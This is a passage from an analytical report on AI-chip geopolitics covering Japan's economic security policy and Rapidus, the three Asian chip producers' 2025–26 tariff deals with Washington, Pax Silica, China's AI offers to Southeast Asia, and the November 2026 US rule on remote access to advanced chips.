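Japan has turned the idea into policy more explicitly than the others. In December 2020, a ruling Liberal Democratic Party committee led by Amari proposed two goals. "Strategic autonomy" means not depending too much on any one country for what Japan needs. "Strategic indispensability" means increasing the number of fields in which other countries need Japan. An economic security law followed in 2022. It supports advanced research and the supply of critical goods, and provides for screening equipment in important infrastructure and keeping some patents secret.

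Parliament revised the law in June 2026 so that the government could also support services linked to critical materials, such as satellite launches. The economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, said the government aimed to keep a key position in international supply chains, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Seeks Public-Private Economic Security Collaboration*. Amari told the *Liberty Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper, that the world was dividing into countries that could make the most advanced chips and countries that had to rely on others, and that Japan's survival depended on being a supplier.

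In a November 2026 interview with Nippon.com, Kazumi Nishikawa, an official at Japan's economy ministry, described a more modest aim. He wants Japanese companies and researchers to have a place in each layer of AI, from materials and power supplies to software, because a country with no part in the work would not understand where the technology was going. He avoided saying that Japan should build its own rival to ChatGPT. The ministry also tells smaller suppliers what AI companies will need next, since many of these suppliers make an important component without seeing the whole supply chain.

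Japan already has this kind of position in photoresist, the film inside chip packages and several types of machine. The private companies that make these products earn their money by selling to everyone. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales peaked at more than 40% in 2024. The Japanese government can refuse export licences, but each refusal loses Japanese companies customers and encourages Chinese rivals, so the companies have strong reasons to hope the government never uses this power.

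### Pressure to match American controls

The United States wants Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, because its own controls on American companies fail if Tokyo Electron sells Chinese factories the machines instead. It reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, and Japan introduced licensing requirements for equipment exports that July. The United States then asked for further restrictions, including limits on servicing machines that Chinese factories already owned. In 2024 it considered applying the foreign direct product rule to Japanese and Dutch equipment.

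China applied pressure in the opposite direction. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe retaliation, and that Toyota had told the Japanese government it feared losing access to critical minerals. Such private threats rarely become public. This one came more than a year before China restricted rare earth exports to Japan over a different matter.

When Washington widened the foreign direct product rule in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose own controls it considered adequate. Japan kept the power to decide what its own companies could export, but in return it had to write rules that Washington found acceptable. Japan's controls still often take effect later than the American ones.

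Japan had room to negotiate because Washington could not enforce its policy well without Japanese machines. Taiwan and South Korea had less room because the foreign direct product rule already governed most of what their companies could make for China.

### Rapidus

Japan's largest chip project, Rapidus, has little to do with the country's traditional strengths. Rapidus wants to make 2-nanometre processors in Hokkaido, in northern Japan. Japanese companies can make sensors and memory but have not made leading-edge processors for many years. Rapidus learned its process from IBM, which developed a 2-nanometre transistor but no longer runs chip factories.

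Rapidus opened a pilot line in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July. It planned to start volume production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). It aims to make 6,000 wafers a month at first and about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of TSMC's total capacity.

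*Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company missed a summer goal for making working SRAM, a setback that became public in late 2026. SRAM is the fast memory built into every processor. Chipmakers use it to test a new process because they can locate a defect exactly from a single faulty cell. Making working SRAM is far harder than making a good transistor. A common test chip holds about 268 million cells of six transistors each, and for half of such chips to work without repairs, no more than about one cell in 390 million may fail.

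Then in December Nikkei reported that Rapidus would start with a standard version of its process, for cars and robots, and delay full production of the high-performance version for AI until fiscal 2028 or later. World Journal's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年* explains that customers for AI chips had asked for more, so the company has to improve the design kit it gives them. The standard chips will bring only small orders, and the delay may affect Rapidus's plans to have positive cash flow in fiscal 2029 and go public in fiscal 2031.

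Nishikawa had called progress very steady only weeks before, and noted that Rapidus had passed the technical reviews of the agency that funds its research. Both accounts can be true if the reviews cover research goals rather than readiness for mass production. TSMC also starts a new process with less demanding products, so doing the standard version first is not in itself a sign of failure. But the missed SRAM goal and the delay make it unlikely that Rapidus will supply many AI processors before 2029.

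Finding customers is Rapidus's other problem. In February the company said it was talking to more than 60 potential customers, and in October it announced 17 partners to help customers with their designs. Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) quotes Nori Chiou, an investor at White Oak Capital, who says the biggest question is still "who will actually fill the fab". An unnamed executive at a potential customer feared that a company leaving TSMC for Rapidus could not go back if things went wrong. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at Omdia, is more hopeful because he thinks many customers' orders are too small to get them enough capacity at TSMC.

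The Japanese government has unusually direct control over Rapidus. It holds about 10% of the voting shares, "golden shares" that let it veto major decisions, and the right to convert its other shares into a voting majority if the company gets into financial trouble. Tokyo therefore has much more say over Rapidus than Taipei has over TSMC, but the rest of the world depends far less on Rapidus.

This makes Rapidus a poor example of indispensability. If it succeeds, it will be the fourth company able to make such chips, after TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so its customers will be able to buy elsewhere. It would do more for Japan's autonomy, by giving Japanese carmakers and robot makers a domestic source if a war cut off Taiwan. A cheaper safeguard is already under construction. TRT World's *Japanese PM backs TSMC's plan for advanced chip production* reports that in February TSMC told Prime Minister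 Takaichi its second plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, would make 3-nanometre chips instead of the 6-nanometre chips originally planned. The plant will have existing customers and an experienced operator, but that operator is based in Taiwan.

There is still a case for both. If Japanese firms stop making leading-edge chips, Japan's suppliers of photoresist and chipmaking machines may lose touch with the processes their products have to fit. Minamikawa expects a leading-edge factory to help those suppliers. TSMC's plants in Japan could also help them somewhat, but TSMC develops its newest processes in Taiwan, while a Japanese foundry would develop them in Japan.

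### What the three governments paid for the same tariff

All three governments made trade deals with the Trump administration in 2025 and early 2026, so the terms allow a rough comparison of their bargaining power. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S.-Taiwan deal features 15 percent 'reciprocal' tariff* (2026) compares the three pledges.

| | Investment pledge to the US | Share of 2024 GDP | Agreed general tariff | American defence treaty |
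|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $250 billion | 31% | 15% | No |
| South Korea | $350 billion | 19% | 15% | Yes |
| Japan | $550 billion | 14% | 15% | Yes |

Taiwan makes the product that the United States would find hardest to replace, yet it pledged the most relative to the size of its economy for the same tariff rate. These shares are only a rough guide because the pledges consist of different kinds of money. Taiwan's is company investment, much of which TSMC would probably have made anyway. South Korea's includes $200 billion in cash, paid over many years, and $150 billion for shipbuilding. Japan's consists mostly of loans and guarantees. Even so, being hard to replace did not get Taiwan better terms, probably in part because it has no defence treaty with the United States. Washington knows that Taipei has nobody else to turn to for its defence.

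Each government obtained a promise that it would do no worse than the others on chips. Washington told Japan that its chip tariff would not exceed the lowest rate given to anyone else. It promised South Korea terms no less favourable than those of a later deal with a comparable chip exporter, which in practice means Taiwan. Taiwan says it has a similar assurance. If Washington honours all three promises, any chip concession Taipei wins should also help its Korean and Japanese competitors. The promises prevent Washington from punishing one supplier alone, but also make it harder for the strongest supplier to get special treatment.

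South Korea's most useful offer centred on American shipyards rather than chips. In November 2025 Washington agreed to support South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines, which Seoul had wanted for years. Memory chips have brought South Korean companies record profits but helped the government less. Japan has used some of its pledge to secure chips for itself. In October 2026 Tokyo agreed to put money from the pledge into a GlobalFoundries factory in New York State, which will make older types of chip in large numbers. Nishikawa worries that the AI boom will draw chipmakers away from the simpler products that Japanese industry needs, so part of Japan's payment to Washington also protects Japanese carmakers from a shortage.

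## Partnerships and Southeast Asia's data centres

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan settled their tariffs with Washington separately. Meanwhile, the United States gathered many of its suppliers into one group, Pax Silica, and China offered other governments free models, cloud services and a place in a new international AI organisation. Both offers extend to Southeast Asia, where AI data centres run mostly on American-designed chips and some of their biggest customers are Chinese. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes it much harder for operators there to keep both the chips and the Chinese customers.

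### What a signature obliges a partner to do

Officials often announce treaties, declarations and company deals on the same day, although these oblige the partners to do very different things.

| Document | Example | What it requires | If a party ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | ASEAN's free-trade agreement with China | Governments must follow its terms under international law | Arbitration or trade retaliation |
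| Political declaration | Pax Silica | Nothing by law; governments state shared aims | Lost goodwill |
| Commercial contract | A cloud company's lease of chips to a customer | The two companies must supply and pay | Damages, through a court or arbitrator |
| Licence condition | Laboratory tests on H200 chips bound for China | The licence holder must comply | Fines, prosecution or no more licences |

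A trade agreement can strongly influence another government's policy. In October 2025 Malaysia signed one with the United States, promising not to ban or cap rare-earth exports to American buyers and to adopt measures similar in effect to some American security restrictions. Both sides had to take further steps before the agreement could take effect. Four months after the signing, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate.

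Political pressure can end a contract even if courts can enforce it. Oracle, an American cloud company, had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years. It cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Licence conditions have the widest reach, because even a Malaysian operator that has no agreement with Washington must meet them to get its next shipment.

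### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Signatories agree that they want to depend less on single suppliers, protect sensitive technology and encourage their companies to invest together. The declaration doesn't name China or set up a fund, tariff preference or way of settling disputes, and its rules would still allow a member to buy all its gallium from China.

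Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign with the United States. Greece, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had joined by the end of February 2026, and Sweden and the Philippines followed in the spring. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the first summit but did not sign there.

Taiwan attended as a guest. In January 2026 American and Taiwanese officials signed a separate joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles, so Taiwan supports Pax Silica without being a full member. This makes little legal difference, since full members get no legal rights either. But even a group built around chips does not treat the leading chip producer as an ordinary member, presumably because several governments want to avoid a quarrel with Beijing over Taiwan's status.

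The best-known Pax Silica project is a planned industrial zone of about 4,000 acres on Luzon, in the Philippines, announced as a site for future factories. Chip plants and smelters take years to build, so no project that began after the first summit can have added much supply by December 2026. A fairer early test is whether members have changed their policies because of the group, which is hard to show. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment, for example, predate Pax Silica by more than two years.

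### Technology and mineral deals with Japan and South Korea

The United States signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with Japan on 28 October 2025 and one with South Korea the next day. Both memoranda cover joint work in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields. They call for the countries' AI safety institutes to work together and for the governments to align their AI export policies more closely. Neither legally requires a country to spend money or change a law.

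Such a memorandum gives little protection, as Britain found. It signed a similar deal in September 2025, and by December Washington had suspended work on it because of trade disagreements. Japan and South Korea have stronger guarantees in their defence treaties, and more at stake in their investment pledges.

The mineral projects are more concrete, because companies have put money into them. Three stand out:

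- **Gallium in Western Australia.** The American company Alcoa, Japanese partners including the trading company Sojitz, and the US and Australian governments plan to recover gallium at an alumina refinery. The target of 100 tonnes a year would be about a tenth of world supply and five times what the United States uses.
- **Industrial diamonds in Georgia.** In February 2026 Washington and Tokyo chose a synthetic-diamond plant, worth about $600 million, as one of the first projects under Japan's $550 billion pledge. China's suspended controls of October 2025 cover some of these diamonds.
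- **A smelter in Tennessee.** Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals company, plans a $7.4 billion plant, with US government investment, that would produce gallium, germanium and antimony as well as zinc. It should start operating in stages from 2029.

The gallium plant would do the most to weaken a Chinese chokepoint, since it alone could supply several times American demand. None of the three supplies yttrium, the metal Japan has the most trouble getting. Japan hopes to find it on its own seabed. Early in 2026 a Japanese research ship raised mud containing rare earths from about 6,000 metres down, near the island of Minamitorishima, and a larger trial is due in 2027. Nobody has yet shown that mining at that depth can be profitable, but a government worried about a cutoff might accept the loss, as it accepts the cost of a stockpile.

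### What China offers

China's most successful offer is its open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, which other countries can adapt to their own languages for free. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen, after earlier versions based on American models. Singapore is a close American partner, so the programme chose Qwen more for its quality and language coverage than out of allegiance to China.

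The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also sell cloud services from data centres they run in Southeast Asia, where they compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A customer can rent a Chinese model and the computer it runs on from the same company.

Hardware is the weak part of China's offer. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was looking for buyers for its Ascend chips in the Gulf and Thailand, but offered only a few thousand of an older model. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China, so selling them abroad leaves fewer for Chinese developers. American pressure also makes buyers hesitate. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could breach its export rules. Within days a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on them, and her ministry withdrew the announcement a day later.

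Beijing also wants a role in writing international AI rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. In November President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal in Gyeongju, South Korea, at a summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. The leaders also adopted an APEC initiative on AI for 2026 to 2030, which both the United States and China supported. China chaired APEC in 2026 and hosted its leaders in Shenzhen. The chair can set the agenda, but APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary.

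The proposed organisation appeals most to governments that are outside Pax Silica and have little say in existing groups of rich countries. Li presented it as a way to share AI more widely. Its value to a poorer member would depend on whether China supplied computing power as well as holding meetings, and China is itself short of computing power.

### The American rule of 19 November 2026

For several years, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced American chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sought to end this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an "interim final rule", which applies immediately while the public can still comment. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce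 Department rule. It contains two licence requirements that are easy to confuse.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. American rules already required licences for about 40 countries and for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the requirement for the five new countries if the exporter reports each month who received the chips, how many they received and how powerful the chips are.

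The customer requirement applies in every foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre gives, or will give, companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, the performance score used in US export rules. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes. It includes Cambodia and Myanmar (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

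The American exemption covers only the destination requirement. An American cloud company can bring chips to Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one if it knows the chips will serve large Chinese customers there. The customer requirement has its own exemption for systems that only recommend products or content, such as software that ranks videos or shopping results.

#### How many chips reach the threshold

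An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the older H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

Access to more than 757 H200s therefore exceeds the limit. At $25,000 each, 758 chips would cost about $19 million. Moonshot reportedly trains its models on about 20,000 Nvidia chips, 26 times as many. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes fewer of the stronger chips to exceed the limit: 574 of AMD's MI325X, 334 of Nvidia's B200 or 223 of its B300. The MI325X also counts as an H200-class chip, because BIS's January 2026 rule easing sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers chips with TPP scores below 21,000. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the limit.

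Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. If a Chinese company rents 200 B200s at each of two sites, it has 7.2 million TPP at each. If the sites share work over a network, BIS counts them together, and the total of 14.4 million TPP requires a licence.

BIS also applies an older test. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now reads this as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power, and claims that the rule always meant this. The two tests catch different cases:

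| H200s in the data centre | H200s a Chinese customer uses | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | No (4.7 million) | Yes |
| 1,200 | 500 | No (7.9 million) | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No |

The older test matters because it puts past business in doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that broke the rule, as the agency reads it, to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Those claims fit poorly with BIS's guidance of 31 May (2026), which allowed bona fide operators who otherwise followed the rules to keep using their chips until further notice. Chinese companies and the operators they rented from had good reason to think that renting was legal.

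#### What suppliers and operators must do

A Taiwanese server maker with an order from a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence simply because the servers are going to Malaysia and the buyer isn't American. It must also ask the buyer who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the buyer refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must then warn the buyer that a later switch to large Chinese customers needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

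Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, and BIS is often slow to issue them. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions". An operator that misses the deadline could probably keep its machines running for a time, but might get no more chips. Public comments close on 19 January, before the deadline, so BIS could still change the terms.

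Officials will decide applications case by case. For the five countries, they will consider how strong the host's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. BIS has also listed penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion. This means a company's chance of getting chips depends partly on how its government behaves, so Washington can put pressure on governments through their companies.

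Joining Pax Silica did not exempt countries from US licence requirements. Singapore was one of the first signatories, and eleven months later the United States listed it as a diversion risk. The United Arab Emirates, another member, also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies. Japan and South Korea are not on the list of destinations. They are treaty allies whose own controls Washington generally trusts, which seems to have mattered more than signing the declaration.

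### How much the rule could take from China

ChinaTalk estimated in November that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share was about a third, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94% of their computing power is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site on Batam, a nearby Indonesian island.

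ChinaTalk calculates that every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's largest clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping a fifth would delay them by more than two months, and stopping half by more than five. The delay in models could be shorter than the delay in computing power, because Chinese developers also learn from American ones.

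The share that BIS stops depends on how many licences it grants, how many customers hide behind other companies, and how broadly officials read the exemption for recommendation systems, none of which is known yet. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Much of ByteDance's business is recommending videos, and if it could call most of its chips recommendation hardware, the rule would miss the biggest customer in Johor.

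Chinese companies can also still rent chips located in the United States, because the rule covers only exports. ChinaTalk expects BIS to close this gap but is less sure that the Commerce Department will enforce the rest of the rule, partly because President Trump has successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for sales to China.

Washington's own licensing record is mixed. BIS returned, undecided, applications by ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Yet it approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data cited in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the H200s licensed for ByteDance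 and Tencent, up to 100,000 each, had to stay outside the mainland. BIS has so far been willing to let Chinese companies buy chips that it selects, and the new rule gives it the same control over the chips they rent.

The rule also tightens the terms for foundries, which directly affects Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Some of those chips will probably get licences later, but until then factories in Taiwan and South Korea lose the orders.

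### How governments and investors reacted

Singapore avoided a quarrel over the new US rules on AI chip exports. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does "not condone" companies using the country to break other countries' laws. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that officials told the Straits Times they were studying the rules. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, so it could point to past enforcement.

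Malaysia had more to lose and still told its data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia was therefore already planning to collect the kind of information BIS wants.

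Indonesia and Thailand host much less Chinese computing power, and the rule mainly threatens their plans. It blocks an easy route for the ByteDance and Alibaba sites there, and the US blacklist from November includes Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary.

China's commerce ministry threatened Washington with countermeasures over its new chip curbs, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). Punishing Malaysia for obeying the curbs would hurt the country where Chinese companies rent most of their foreign chips.

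Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after the rule came out, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. The article also cites an analyst's estimate that an earlier American chip rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects similar delays but thinks uncertainty is doing more harm for now, because lenders withhold money until a developer can give a delivery date for its chips. Some Malaysian deals had stopped even before the rule came out, he said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

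The losses will fall unevenly. Operators with Chinese customers now need two licences instead of none, and telecoms companies, universities and state AI projects that want their own chips need at least one. Companies that rent from Amazon or Microsoft are much less affected. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the aim as closing a loophole that Chinese firms used, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals.

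### Who is gaining influence

The analyst John Lee argues that China has the better commercial plan, and a good deal of evidence supports him. Free models suit countries that can't afford to build their own. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese open models had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. Chinese companies also bring their own customers. ByteDance rents space in Johor to run its apps, so the landlord has a tenant before the building is finished.

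Investment figures are less favourable to China. The table totals some of the largest cloud and data-centre spending plans announced between 2021 and early 2025.

| Host | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | $16.9 billion (Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | $2.1 billion (ByteDance) |
| Thailand | $6 billion (Amazon, Google) | $8.8 billion (TikTok) |
| Indonesia | $6.7 billion (Amazon, Microsoft) | $0.5 billion (Tencent) |
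| Total | $29.6 billion | $11.4 billion |

The American total is more than two and a half times the Chinese one, but $16.2 billion of it comes from Amazon plans that run for about 15 years, while TikTok's plan for Thailand runs for five. Per year, TikTok alone promised Thailand more than Amazon promised the three countries together. The table also excludes the rent Chinese companies pay to operators such as DayOne. These operators built many of Johor's data centres.

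American companies have the stronger position in AI chips, the one input everyone needs. Chinese firms in Johor rent Nvidia chips, so even China's commercial success in the region has depended on American hardware. Lee's argument would be much stronger if Huawei could fill Johor's data centres with its Ascend chips, but it will have few to spare for some years.

Neither China nor the United States has a clear lead in regional opinion. Each year the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks about 2,000 officials, academics, business people and others which of the two Southeast Asia should choose if it had to. China led with 50.5% in 2024, the United States with 52.3% in 2025, and China with about 52% in 2026. These changes are weak evidence of a trend because they are small and the sample isn't random. The institute also gives each country equal weight, so Laos counts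 as much as Indonesia. Opinion varies much more between countries than between years. In 2025 more than 70% of respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia chose China, while large majorities in the Philippines and Vietnam chose the United States.

The United States has a better record of changing what governments do. Malaysia withdrew its Huawei announcement within a day. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export or trans-ship high-performance American chips, and in November 2026 it told its data centres to obey a rule that threatened its own industry. It did all this even though most of those surveyed in Malaysia would side with China. Malaysia had its own reasons to want cleaner trade, so American pressure may not explain every step, but it is the most likely reason the government withdrew the Huawei announcement so quickly.

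China has few comparable cases. Singapore's use of Qwen is a success for Alibaba, but no government changed its policy for Beijing as a result. Open weights give Beijing little leverage, because users would keep the models they already have even if it stopped new releases. A chip supplier has more leverage because buyers need new chips, spare parts and permission.

The American advantage weakens each time Washington uses it, because each new rule gives Southeast Asian buyers another reason to want a second supplier. Huawei will have more chips to sell in a few years than it has now. Washington has also treated Singapore, a partner, much like a country it distrusts. If Chinese chips become plentiful and good enough, governments that complied with American rules in 2026 because they had no choice may become less willing to do so.

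### Does hosting data centres give a country leverage?

Malaysia has approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021. The figure overstates the country's bargaining power, because approved investment is not the same as money spent, and most of the cost of an AI data centre is for imported chips and servers. Malaysia supplies the land, water, electricity and permits. It got much of the business because Singapore, short of land and power, stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022.

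A host country does have some power over a data centre once it is built. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain", an idea from Raymond Vernon's work on multinational companies around 1970. A company can compare countries and demand good terms before it invests, but once it has built a mine or a factory that it can't move, the government can raise taxes or tighten the rules. Malaysia raised electricity charges for large users such as data centres in July 2025, and companies continued to build data centres there.

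AI chips weaken the host country's bargaining position because they go out of date quickly. If an operator replaces its chips every five years, a cluster of 36,000 needs 7,200 new ones a year to stay the same size. Each batch needs an American licence if the operator isn't American. Malaysia can put pressure on a company that has already built a data centre there, but the US government can leave that company with outdated chips by refusing licences for replacements.

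Hosting gives Malaysia more leverage over China than over the United States. Chinese companies have most of their known foreign computing power in Johor, and finding as much space and electricity elsewhere would take a year or more. Kuala Lumpur could in theory ask Beijing for something in return for keeping those sites open. The new rule weakens that leverage, since Washington can now close the sites too. It also makes the leverage dangerous to use, because BIS would see a promise to protect Chinese tenants as tolerating evasion.

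Malaysia's chip factories give it more leverage over Washington than its data centres do. The country carries out about 13% of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, and American companies such as Intel have worked there for decades. Moving that work would take years, and a stoppage would hurt American manufacturers at once. But Malaysia would lose the factory jobs, which far outnumber those in data centres, and its government has shown no sign of threatening a stoppage.
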